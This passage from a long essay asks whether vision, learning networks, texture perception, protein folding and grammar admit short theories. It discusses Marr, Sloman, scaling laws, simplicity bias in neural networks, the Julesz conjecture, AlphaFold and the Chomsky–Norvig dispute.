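POPEYE ended around 1978, when Sloman failed to get a grant to extend it. In notes he added to the book in 2001, he blamed this partly on Marr's growing influence. According to Sloman, Marr thought that programs which mixed evidence from the image with knowledge of what it might show addressed a false problem, and that artificial pictures had misled the people who wrote them. In his view, natural images contain far more information, and a visual system that used it would not need such elaborate interaction between levels.

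Sloman replied that people can read the artificial pictures, as well as cartoons, so a theory of human vision has to explain how they do it. He added that natural images are often poor too, because of mist, dirty windows, leaves in the way, fast movement or damaged eyes. A theory that works only with clear images would leave out much of what people do.

Sloman and Marr partly agreed. Sloman's chapter cites Marr's work as an example of how the earliest stages of vision could do without knowledge of objects, and Marr thought that separating a figure from its background would require many facts about how matter looks. They disagreed about how far vision can get before it needs stored knowledge. Present-day networks support Marr on clear photographs, since many of them recognise objects in a single pass from image to answer. But Kohitij Kar and colleagues reported in 2019 on pictures that monkeys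 could recognise and single-pass networks could not. Signals identifying the object appeared in the monkeys' visual cortex about 30 milliseconds later for these pictures than for easy ones. The delay suggests that the brain uses feedback when a picture is hard, though the feedback need not carry the sort of knowledge that POPEYE had about words.

Sloman himself later found faults in the project. POPEYE dealt only with straight edges, not with movement or solid shapes. He had also assumed that all visual processes contribute to one description of the scene, but came to think that some control posture or trigger actions directly.

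### When the stored rule is wrong

Sloman admitted that shortcuts of this kind are "highly fallible" in unusual situations. He thought relying on them could still be rational, since an animal with an enemy close behind has no time to prove that it should run. He saw rationality mostly as choosing among trade-offs, an idea that resource-rational analysis later made precise.

A familiar pattern can also stop people from finding something better when they do have time. In a study published in 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with a well-known way to force checkmate in five moves and a less familiar way to do it in three. Players who had seen the five-move solution said they were looking for a shorter one, but recordings of their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the first. When the experimenters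 changed the position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, players found the shorter one.

Search doesn't necessarily correct a bad stored judgement either. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. In results published in 2023, it won more than 97 per cent of its games, mainly by getting KataGo to misjudge large rings of stones. KataGo searched ahead in these games, but it evaluated the positions it reached with the same network that misjudged the rings.

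Redundant rules also have to agree with the knowledge they came from. When the price of a coffee goes up from $3.90 to $4.10, the register needs one new number. The shop assistant has to replace every remembered total that includes a coffee, and a menu of 40 items has 40 such totals for pairs alone. If she forgets to update the total for a coffee and a bun, she will charge $5.40 when she remembers and $5.60 when she adds. Correct totals don't show which she is doing, but an observer can find out by changing a price and checking which of her answers are out of date.

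In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues changed individual facts inside language models and then asked the models about other facts that followed from them. The models often gave answers that still fitted the old fact. We would expect this if the models had stored many of the consequences separately, but the editing methods may instead have been too crude to change the original fact everywhere it mattered.

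## The view that learning is simple and what is learned is not

Every network in the last few examples came out of a training program much shorter than the network. Several researchers base a third position in the dispute on this fact. They expect to find a short theory of how a system learns, but not of what it contains once it has learned. The theory would specify the system's goal, its architecture (how its parts are arranged before training), its learning rule and the source of its data.

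In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that a programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers can inspect all of the trained network's millions of weights, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording compared tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody has found such a short list for Go. People can write down useful rules, but any short list leaves out others that would still add a lot. Lillicrap and Kording thought networks that recognise objects were also hard to compress. At the time, researchers couldn't easily shrink a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000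 adjustable numbers. That was far fewer than the original millions, but nobody could read the result as a theory.

Lillicrap and Kording argued that what is learned is not simple because much of the world consists of facts that don't follow from other facts. Nobody could deduce, for example, that balloons are rubber or foil, or that clowns and children often hold them. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, so an account of perception that included this knowledge would be long even if everything else about vision were simple. Lillicrap and Kording did expect short models to work where the world is simple, as it is for the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns.

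They thought the same division might hold for brains. Human DNA contains at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. A brain has over 100 trillion adjustable connections, and storing just one bit for each would take about 17,000 times as much information. Genes therefore can't specify the connections one by one. But 750 megabytes is only an upper limit, and a long theory of learning would also fit within it. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording suggested in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain optimises many different goals, which vary between regions and change as a person develops. If so, the theory of how brains learn might itself be a list rather than something simple.

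Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues turned the idea into a research programme in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), advising neuroscientists to look for the brain's goals, learning rules and architecture. The right ones may be hard to recognise. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with very different goals and architectures predicted the brain's visual responses about equally well.

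### Fitting the world without finding its rules

Lillicrap and Kording accepted that someone might one day find a compact description of a trained network. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, are more doubtful. They compare learning to natural selection, which fits animals to their surroundings without any understanding of the principles involved. People mistake the results for elegant design. Hasson and colleagues call this kind of learning direct fit.

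To illustrate this view, Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, a curve that their ideal model described with a single adjustable number. The network predicted new points as well as the ideal model did between −5 and 5, where the training points lay, but poorly outside that range. The researchers then replaced the outer parts of the curve with a line generated by a random process. The sine formula was now useless there, but the same network, retrained on 30,000 points from the whole range, fitted all of it. They think brains usually face a world like the second curve, and cope by having so much experience that most new situations fall between old ones.

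The demonstration shows that a network can predict well without finding the rule behind its data, but small networks trained to add numbers on a clock face do seem to find the rule. Hasson and colleagues also concede that direct-fit models still fell short on some kinds of high-level thinking.

They attribute much of what a network learns to the structure of the world. In an experiment they describe, researchers shuffled the labels on a set of images and trained a network on them. It memorised nearly all the false labels but learned nothing that helped with new images. When trained with the correct labels, the same network also learned nearly all the training images, but it could label new ones too. The goal, architecture and learning rule were the same in both cases, so a theory that left out the structure of the data couldn't explain the difference.

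*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* applies the idea to animals. Its simulations suggest that direct fit is a workable way to learn to see. It describes direct-fit models as complex but "conceptually simple", because the fitting process is simple. This is fair if "simple" refers to the fitting process and not to the finished visual system.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reached a similar view from the history of engineering. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers made early progress by building their own knowledge into programs. General methods based on search and learning, which could use ever more computing power, later outperformed those programs. His list of discarded ideas about vision includes edges and generalised cylinders, which closely resemble the shapes in Marr's stick figures. Sutton concluded that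 the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that programmers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

The history does not establish that conclusion, because learning programs would have outperformed hand-written knowledge in either of two cases. The right contents may be endless, or they may be compact and the programmers had picked the wrong ones.

Sutton was advising people who build machines, and he valued search as highly as learning. Richards and colleagues hoped to explain what the brain's neurons do by its goals and learning rules. Hasson and colleagues warn against reading much into what the neurons do, because a pattern that looks like a principle of the brain may only reflect the structure of the data or the experiment. Lillicrap and Kording are the most cautious of the four. They recommend studying learning first because nobody has yet found a short description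 of a trained network, and they suggest trying to prove whether one is possible.

### A smooth law from a pile of separate skills

As a language model grows or trains on more text, its average error falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase multiplies the error by about the same fraction. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that such a regular law doesn't require something equally regular inside the network.

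They assumed that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful much more often than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first. If the skill in position k is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), then a network that has learned the first n skills still fails whenever it needs a later one. The total frequency of those cases is proportional to

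Σ k^−(a+1), summed over all k > n, ≈ ∫ k^−(a+1) dk from n to ∞ = n^−a / a

If every skill reduces the error by the same amount when it applies, the remaining error falls roughly as n^−a. The table gives the percentage of the removable error left for three values of a.

| Skills learned | a = 1 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 31 | 78 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 13 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 5.1 | 54 |
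| 10,000 | 0.0061 | 2.0 | 44 |

Multiplying the number of skills by ten divides the error by about 10 in the first column, 2.5 in the second and 1.2 in the third. Michaud and colleagues measured the last value of a in Pythia, a family of language models. At that value, halving the error takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

They assumed that every skill takes up the same number of weights, so a network ten times as large can hold ten times as many skills. They also assumed that a network learns a skill only after seeing a certain number of examples of it. Because later skills are rarer, ten times as much data yields fewer than ten times as many skills. With a = 0.4, it yields about five times as many, which roughly halves the error. Ten times as many weights would cut the error to 40 per cent of its original value.

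The derivation gives the same curve whatever the skills are, whether rules of grammar, facts about balloons or the ability to continue a series of numbers. A short law can therefore describe a system whose contents nobody could summarise. Michaud and colleagues likened the quanta to the mindless agents in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 parts. In each part, the network had to work out whether the number of ones among three particular digits out of 100 was odd or even. The researchers made the parts appear with frequencies that matched a = 0.4. Networks learned each part fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average error fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills and their frequencies into the task.

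The evidence from real language is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 words and word fragments that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would have changed its weights in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one consisting of places where the model had to continue a numbered sequence. If the groups are skills, their theory predicts that group size should fall with rank with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and some of the curves didn't look like clean power laws. A simulation with a lot of random noise produced similar curves.

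The researchers considered their riskiest assumption to be that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, most predictions improved at several sizes instead of all at once. This could mean that each prediction draws on several skills, or that learning is gradual at every level. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same exponents for size and data from a model of how the data are structured, and suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel. Other theories explain the power law without separate skills, for example by the number of dimensions along which the data vary. The scaling laws are therefore compatible with what is learned being untidy, but they are not evidence for it.

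### Why networks that could fit anything find simple answers

A large network could fit its training examples in countless ways, most of which would be useless on new examples. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, investigated why networks usually find one of the useful ways. They used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured a function's complexity by how short a compression method could make its list of 128 answers, which roughly estimates the function's description length.

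Before any training, researchers gave networks random weights 100 million times and recorded which functions the networks computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. This matters because there are many more complicated functions. In the ideal case, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as many functions with a complexity of 60 bits as with 20, but a random network is a trillion times less likely to compute any particular 60-bit function than any particular 20-bit one. The two levels of complexity are therefore equally likely before training, and the training examples can determine which one the network learns.

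Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance. The networks did much better when the target function was simple. To test whether a bias toward simple functions was responsible, the researchers weakened it in other networks by starting them with larger random weights. In these networks, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but the networks made many more mistakes on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complicated targets. The study was published in a journal as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025).

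This is good evidence for a short theory of learning, one with the same form as the ideal observer's calculation, where the prior is the network's initial bias toward some functions. It doesn't follow that trained networks are simple. The simplest function that fits a large collection of facts about balloons still has to include those facts. A simple function can also be computed by a complicated mechanism, and Mingard and colleagues measured only the networks' outputs, not how the networks computed them.

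What is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. The sine wave has a very short formula, but the network that Hasson and colleagues trained on part of it did not continue the wave beyond that part. A preference for simplicity can also cause a network to make mistakes. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that engineers have long failed to solve probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data. For example, a network might learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

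### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and 12 coauthors, including Michaud, make the fullest case that a mathematical theory of training is possible. They call this theory learning mechanics and argue that parts of it already exist, including simplified networks whose training researchers can work out exactly and several regularities that hold across many real networks.

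Scaling laws are one of these regularities. Another is neural collapse, which appears in networks that sort inputs into classes. By the end of training, the last layer before the output responds in nearly the same way to every member of a class, and the average responses to different classes are equally far apart. With three classes, these averages form an equilateral triangle.

A third regularity is that training becomes unstable when the curvature (second derivative) of the error exceeds 2/η, where each step is η times the slope. The network with one weight that learned to turn 2 into 3 had a squared error of (2w − 3)², whose curvature is 8, so each step multiplies the distance from the best weight by 1 − 8η. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks to a fifth at every step. With η = 0.3, the weight overshoots the best value at every step, and the distance grows by a factor of 1.4.

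In a large network, the curvature changes as the weights do. When every training step uses all the examples, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it, a state called the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can explain why it stays there (overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions), but nobody has fully explained why it rises.

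The programme has larger gaps. No theory can reliably predict the exponent of a scaling law from the data and the architecture. Simon and colleagues also leave open whether networks in general minimise some definite kind of complexity, so they don't treat the results on simple functions as settled. Different networks often represent their inputs in similar ways, but how similar they appear depends on the measure.

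Simon and colleagues model their theory on physics, which can describe a gas with a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording had warned against applying this comparison to brains. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry effects of experience from as far back as birth. But the two groups had different goals. Lillicrap and Kording argued that no short description could do what the brain does, such as recognising objects. Simon and colleagues want to predict quantities such as the average error, and write that their theory should not try to describe everything. Neural collapse, for instance, is the same whether the classes are breeds of dog or makes of car.

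Simon and colleagues leave the study of a network's contents to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. A theory of training could help that field by testing its assumptions, such as the belief that a circuit occupies only a small part of a network, and by explaining how circuits form. Interpretability researchers would in turn supply findings for the theory to explain. Simon and colleagues add a third kind of study, the "psychology" of a model's abilities and goals, and liken the three roughly to Marr's levels, with learning mechanics at the bottom. The comparison fits poorly because Marr's bottom level covers what carries out a procedure, while a theory of training explains how a network acquired it. Nishihara's separate levels for learning suit such a theory better.

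### What a theory of learning leaves unexplained

We can know that the shop assistant remembers whatever comes up often without knowing which of her totals are out of date. Similarly, a theory of how Go programs improve by playing themselves doesn't explain why KataGo misjudged large rings of stones. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raises the problem for artificial networks, where researchers already know the connections, learning rule and entire training history but still have to work out what it would mean to understand the network.

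Supporters of the learning view can reply that some specific behaviours are predictable from the training. Hasson and colleagues predict that a face-recognition network trained only on Western faces will do badly with East Asian ones, and the reason is clear without looking inside the network. Lillicrap and Kording add that, for anyone who wants to change a system, knowing how it learned is more useful than knowing its weights. If KataGo misjudges rings because it seldom met them in training, its developers can add examples and retrain it. They tried this, with mixed results. Tom Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 that newly trained attackers could still beat the improved versions.

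The results on simple functions also limit this reply. Mingard and colleagues trained networks 1,000 times on the same 64 examples, changing the random starting weights, and got many different functions. All of them fit the training examples but gave different answers on other inputs. The goal, architecture, learning rule and data together did not determine how any one network would respond to a new input, though the theory could predict how often each level of complexity would turn up. Anyone who has to vouch for a single network would still need to test it or find out what it had learned.

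## What became of Marr's own test cases: texture, protein folding and grammar

Marr said there might be no clean theory of how people see texture, how proteins fold or how grammar works. Researchers have had almost fifty years since then to find one.

### Texture

People can tell some pairs of textures apart at a glance, and others only by examining them closely. In 1973 Béla Julesz and his colleagues proposed that people can't tell two textures apart at a glance if their first-order and second-order statistics are the same. This short rule is known as the Julesz conjecture.

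In a black-and-white texture, the first-order statistic is the proportion of the area that is black. For a second-order statistic, imagine dropping a stick of fixed length and direction onto the texture many times and counting how often both ends land on black. There is one such statistic for every length and direction. Third-order statistics use the three corners of a triangle in the same way. These two rows of cells have the same first-order and second-order statistics:

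| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| A | ■■■□□□■□■□□■ |
| B | ■■□□□□■■□■□■ |

Each row has six black cells, with two pairs of adjacent black cells, two pairs two cells apart, one pair three apart, and matching counts at every other distance up to 11. The rows differ in their third-order statistics, since only row A has three consecutive black cells.

Marr admired the conjecture that people cannot tell apart textures with the same second-order statistics. He considered it a clean theory and admitted that his own account of texture was less attractive, since it relied on many processes for grouping marks, with messy details and seemingly arbitrary preferences, such as one for vertical and horizontal arrangements. He doubted the conjecture partly because Julesz had found textures with different second-order statistics that people could not tell apart. But the conjecture allows such textures, and refuting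 it required textures that had the same second-order statistics and still looked different.

For several years nobody found a convincing pair of textures that had the same second-order statistics but could be told apart at a glance. Turning a letter upside down leaves its second-order statistics unchanged, so a texture of upright As has the same second-order statistics as one with inverted As in the same places. *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture* (Yellott, 1993) recounts that people usually couldn't tell such pairs apart at a glance, even when the letter looked quite different upside down.

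In 1978 Julesz, Edgar Gilbert and Jonathan Victor published a pair of textures that people could easily tell apart. For the "even" texture, a computer colours each cell in the top row and left column of a grid black or white with equal probability. It then fills in the rest so that every two-by-two block contains an even number of black cells. The "odd" texture has an odd number in every block. There are 16 ways to colour a block, eight even and eight odd. The table gives the chance that particular cells in a block are all black.

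| Cells that must be black | Even texture | Odd texture | Coin tosses throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen cell | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two chosen cells | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Three chosen cells | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| All four | 1/8 | 0 | 1/16 |

The textures differ only when one considers four cells together, yet people see the difference immediately. By 1981 Julesz had given up the conjecture.

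Yellott later found a flaw in this refutation. The statistics of the odd and even textures match only on average, over all the images that each procedure could produce. Samples measuring 50 by 50 cells differ in their second-order statistics, so strictly speaking they don't test the original conjecture. Yellott also proved that any two finite images with the same third-order statistics are identical, apart from their position, so a third-order version of the conjecture can't fail.

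André Gagalowicz had made textures that people easily told apart although their second-order statistics differed by only about 2 per cent. Yellott then made a pair whose second-order statistics matched exactly. One texture repeats a triangular cluster of six Ts, and the other keeps the triangle but turns each T upside down. He reported that the two seem quite easy to tell apart, though he gave no measurements.

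Victor, Conte and Chubb (2017), in *Textures as Probes of Visual Processing*, avoid the problem with finite images by defining a texture as a collection of images, of which any one picture is a sample. They agree that the conjecture is false, but still accept its broader idea that the visual system extracts particular statistics from an image, with different kinds emerging at successive stages.

Julesz replaced his conjecture with a theory of textons, small features that the visual system detects across a whole scene at once. In *Textons, the Fundamental Elements in Preattentive Vision and Perception of Textures*, he and James Bergen proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only when the density of textons differs. This rule is as short as the old one, but it needs a list of textons. In *Micropattern Properties and Presentation Conditions Influencing Visual Texture Discrimination*,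 Gurnsey and Browse listed the textons as elongated blobs, line ends and line crossings. They argued that nobody had shown that line ends and crossings work independently of the overall arrangement of each small pattern.

Researchers have mostly continued to model texture with statistics. They measure a photograph of bark, say, and adjust an image of random noise until its statistics match. If the result looks like bark, they have measured enough. The colour version of Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli's 2000 model uses about 3,000 distinct statistics, and a model that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2015 uses 176,640. In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) trained a network to learn which statistics to use and needed only 512. On most of the uniform textures they tested, a program that estimates how similar images look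 to people scored their results above those of the Gatys model. Using 1,024 statistics made no noticeable difference.

These 512 numbers describe a texture concisely, but they don't amount to a short theory of texture, because anyone reproducing the results would need all the weights of the trained neural network that calculates them.

### A short reason for a long list

*Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* (Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues, 2014) offers a theory of why people notice some statistics more than others. It proposes that the brain should devote most effort to features that vary widely in natural scenes, because these reveal most about what is there. The team removed the average correlations between pairs of points from 724 photographs, converted the results to black and white cells, and measured how much the statistics of two-by-two blocks varied from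 patch to patch. Relations between cells that share an edge varied most, followed by those between diagonal neighbours, among all four cells, and among three.

Four people then had 0.12 seconds to find a patch of artificial texture against random noise, or a patch of noise against the texture. Their sensitivity to the different statistics followed the same order, and with a single scaling factor the two sets of measurements also matched closely in size. The Julesz conjecture could not explain why people are more sensitive to four-cell patterns, which distinguish the odd and even textures, than to three-cell patterns. The explanation is that four-cell patterns vary more in nature.

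*Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* (Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with three shades instead of two. The researchers used photographs to predict 311 thresholds for second-order statistics, and half the predictions were within 13 per cent of the measured value. But chance alone would have done fairly well. The typical error on a logarithmic scale was 0.13, compared with 0.24 to 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the thresholds and 0.16 to 0.22 in a stricter version of the test. Some errors were also systematic. For example, people were slightly better than predicted at detecting two correlations that occurred together.

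The same principle of efficiency can give opposite predictions, depending on what limits the system. Near the eye, the main limit is how much information the nerves can carry, so the most efficient system compresses the signals that vary most. Hermundstad and colleagues argue that the visual cortex is limited instead by having too few samples of the scene, and so should be most sensitive to those signals. Without independent evidence about which limit applies, the theory could explain either result.

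Even so, the theory is a short statement of what the system does and why, and it predicts hundreds of measurements, though researchers also need the photographs to make those predictions. Marr doubted that anyone would find a theory of this kind for texture. He could still be right about the grouping processes he thought texture vision relied on, because the theory doesn't describe them.

### Protein folding

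A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Marr suspected that too many forces determine that shape for any simplified account to work. He wrote that the most promising studies used brute force, simulating the amino acids in detail until the chain settled. He cited a 1975 paper by Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel, which was an odd example because they had deliberately used a very simple representation of the chain. Under some conditions, it still folded into roughly the right shape.

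Folding already had a candidate for a clean theory. The American biochemist Christian Anfinsen had shown that some proteins refold by themselves after being unravelled, and proposed that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest free energy:

natural shape = the shape x that minimises G(x), for a given sequence and surroundings

This states what the chain "computes" but not how, so it may be no more useful than defining the goal of chess as taking the opponent's king. Marr noted that exhaustive search would in principle solve chess, but he thought the methods people actually use were the interesting part. Cyrus Levinthal argued in 1969 that proteins can't use exhaustive search either. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes to try, yet many small proteins fold in less than a second.

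Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the final shape of a single protein chain. In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, AlphaFold's median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, excluding the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. John Jumper and colleagues described the system in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

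AlphaFold is a neural network trained on known structures, and it predicts a protein's shape without simulating folding. Its input includes the protein's own sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other species. The related sequences contain clues about the shape because, if two amino acids touch, a change in one often requires a change in the other. Positions that change together across species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

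A network could use these clues without learning anything about energy, but James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022) that AlphaFold had learned something like an energy function. They proposed that AlphaFold uses the related sequences to find roughly the right shape, and the learned function then guides it to the exact one. To test this, they withheld the related sequences and gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence with a candidate shape. AlphaFold's confidence in its output ranked the candidates by quality more accurately than existing methods did.

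A function that ranks protein shapes well need not measure physical energy. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two shapes. Together, the versions found both shapes for 35 per cent of the proteins that were probably in the training data, but for only one of seven that were not. AlphaFold's confidence scores also failed to distinguish high-energy shapes from low-energy ones. The researchers concluded that some of AlphaFold's successes came from memory.

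The evidence for stored patterns is more direct in protein language models, which learn by filling in missing amino acids in millions of sequences. Zhidian Zhang, Ovchinnikov and colleagues studied one called ESM-2 in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024). When they hid most of a sequence, ESM-2 best recovered its predictions of which parts touch if they left the short stretches around those parts visible. A model that computed the shape of the whole chain should have needed more of the sequence. They concluded that ESM-2 stores pairs of short patterns that tend to touch, along with statistics about which amino acids change together.

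The two results are compatible because they concern different networks. AlphaFold receives the related sequences as input, whereas ESM-2 takes one sequence at a time and must store what it learned from the others in its weights. ESM-2 may well rely more on a long list for this reason.

### Predicting the shape and explaining the folding

Neither network explains how a real protein chain reaches its shape. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane compared the intermediate shapes produced by several prediction programs, including AlphaFold, with folding experiments. They reported that the programs were worse at predicting the type of folding pathway than a simple rule based on features such as chain length.

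Some short theories do predict how folding happens. Kevin Plaxco, Kim Simons and David Baker found in 1998 that small proteins tend to fold faster when the parts that touch in the final shape are close together along the chain. The average separation along the chain between those parts accounted on its own for much of the variation in folding speed.

The brute-force approach that Marr praised also produced some general rules. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues simulated 12 small proteins atom by atom, using the same energy function for all of them. The proteins folded repeatedly into the correct shapes. Most followed one main route, in which the parts that formed first tended to be those that already formed occasionally in the unfolded chain. This pattern is simple, but finding it took an enormous simulation, and larger proteins may not follow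 it. The pattern, rather than AlphaFold's success, is the reason to think Marr may have been too pessimistic about small proteins.

### Grammar

Marr wrote that Chomsky's theory of English syntax was exactly what he meant by a computational theory, but a few pages later he suggested that there might be no such theory of grammar. A speaker has to turn thoughts that aren't arranged in a line into a sequence of words, and a listener has to turn the words back into thoughts. The rules of syntax might be convenient habits for doing this "tedious but vital operation" rather than deep principles. An abstract grammar would then only approximate a set of processes that are "all the theory that there is".

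Chomsky has always held that there is more to find. English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" by moving the second "is" to the front. Moving the first would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule depends on how the words group into phrases rather than on their order. Chomsky argues that children hear too few such sentences to learn the rule from examples alone, so they must be born expecting rules based on phrases. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested children aged three to five in 1987 and found that they made other mistakes with such questions, but not the mistake of moving the first "is".

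Since the 1990s, Chomsky has tried to reduce the common core of all languages to a single operation called Merge, which combines two things into a set:

Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}

Merging "the" with "dog" gives {the, dog}, which a speaker can merge with something else, and so on without limit. If this is right, a theory of the core of grammar could hardly be shorter, though words and the differences between languages must be described separately. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* (2002) runs to more than 1,800 pages, but Chomsky distinguishes the core from a periphery of idioms and historical accidents. This distinction is reasonable in principle, but it makes his view harder to test, because his supporters can assign an awkward fact to the periphery.

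At a meeting at MIT in 2011, Chomsky criticised researchers who judge statistical models by how well they match raw data. He thought this was a new and poor standard of success in science. He later compared the approach to predicting what will happen outside a window by feeding a computer endless videos of the view. The predictions might be better than a physicist's, but he wouldn't consider them physics.

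Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He pointed out that search engines, speech recognition and translation all relied on statistical models, and argued that describing facts accurately has always been part of science. His main point was that language is too much a product of evolution and cultural change for a few simple rules to capture. His example was the spelling rule "i before e except after c". In a trillion words of English text, "cie" appeared almost three times as often as "cei", because of words such as "science" and "society".

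Norvig also answered an argument Chomsky made in 1957. Chomsky observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and its reverse is not, though probably neither had ever occurred in English, and concluded that probability couldn't explain the difference. In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text. The model grouped words into classes, so it could estimate the probability of combinations it had never seen, and it rated the sentence about 200,000 times as probable as its reverse. Pereira's result refutes Chomsky's argument about that sentence, but not his view that grammar has a short core.

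### The argument about language models

Language models reopened the dispute because they write grammatical sentences without anyone programming a grammar into them. Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) that the models learn syntax together with meaning just by predicting text, which believers in an inborn grammar had thought impossible. He considers them real theories of language, more precise than anything linguists have written, because researchers can test them on any sentence.

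In an essay in *The New York Times* that March, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull compared such models to someone who can predict that a dropped apple will fall but can't say why. They claimed that the models learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily, and therefore can't explain why human languages are the way they are. In a reply to Piantadosi, Roni Katzir added that the models, unlike people, don't distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely unlikely ones.

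*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), by Julie Kallini and colleagues, tested the claim about impossible languages by altering English text into forms that no human language takes. Some versions shuffled the words, and others put a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. Small language models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. Tim Hunter objected that the study lacked the crucial comparison, between a rule that counts words and an otherwise similar rule based on phrases. In 2025, Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated the experiment with more languages and found that in most cases the same kind of model learned the real and impossible versions equally easily.

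The amount of training text is another difficulty. GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from roughly 200 billion words, whereas a child hears perhaps 100 million by the age of 13. However, in a 2023 competition that limited entrants to 100 million words, the best model did about as well on a grammar test as some models trained on far more.

Even a model that learned language exactly as children do would leave Marr's question open. It would show that a learner can do without an inborn grammar, but what it learned could still be a few rules or a huge collection of habits. Piantadosi's argument is much stronger against Chomsky's account of how grammar gets into the mind than against the idea that grammar has a short description.

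### What nobody can prove

No one has shown that any of the three cases lacks a clean theory, and there is a mathematical reason why this is hard to show. Suppose a program could find the length of the shortest description of any string of digits. Someone could add a few lines to make it go through all possible strings and print the first one that has no description shorter than a million bits. The extended program might be only 10,000 bits long, but it would itself be a description of that string. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist.

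Gregory Chaitin extended this argument to proofs in the 1970s. For any consistent set of axioms, there is some length beyond which nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular string has no shorter description. Yet nearly all strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits.

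These results apply only loosely to scientific theories. They concern exact descriptions, while a theory of texture may be allowed some errors. They also place no limit on how long a computer would take to produce the string from its description. With limits on both length and time, someone could in principle check every candidate, but in practice there would be far too many.

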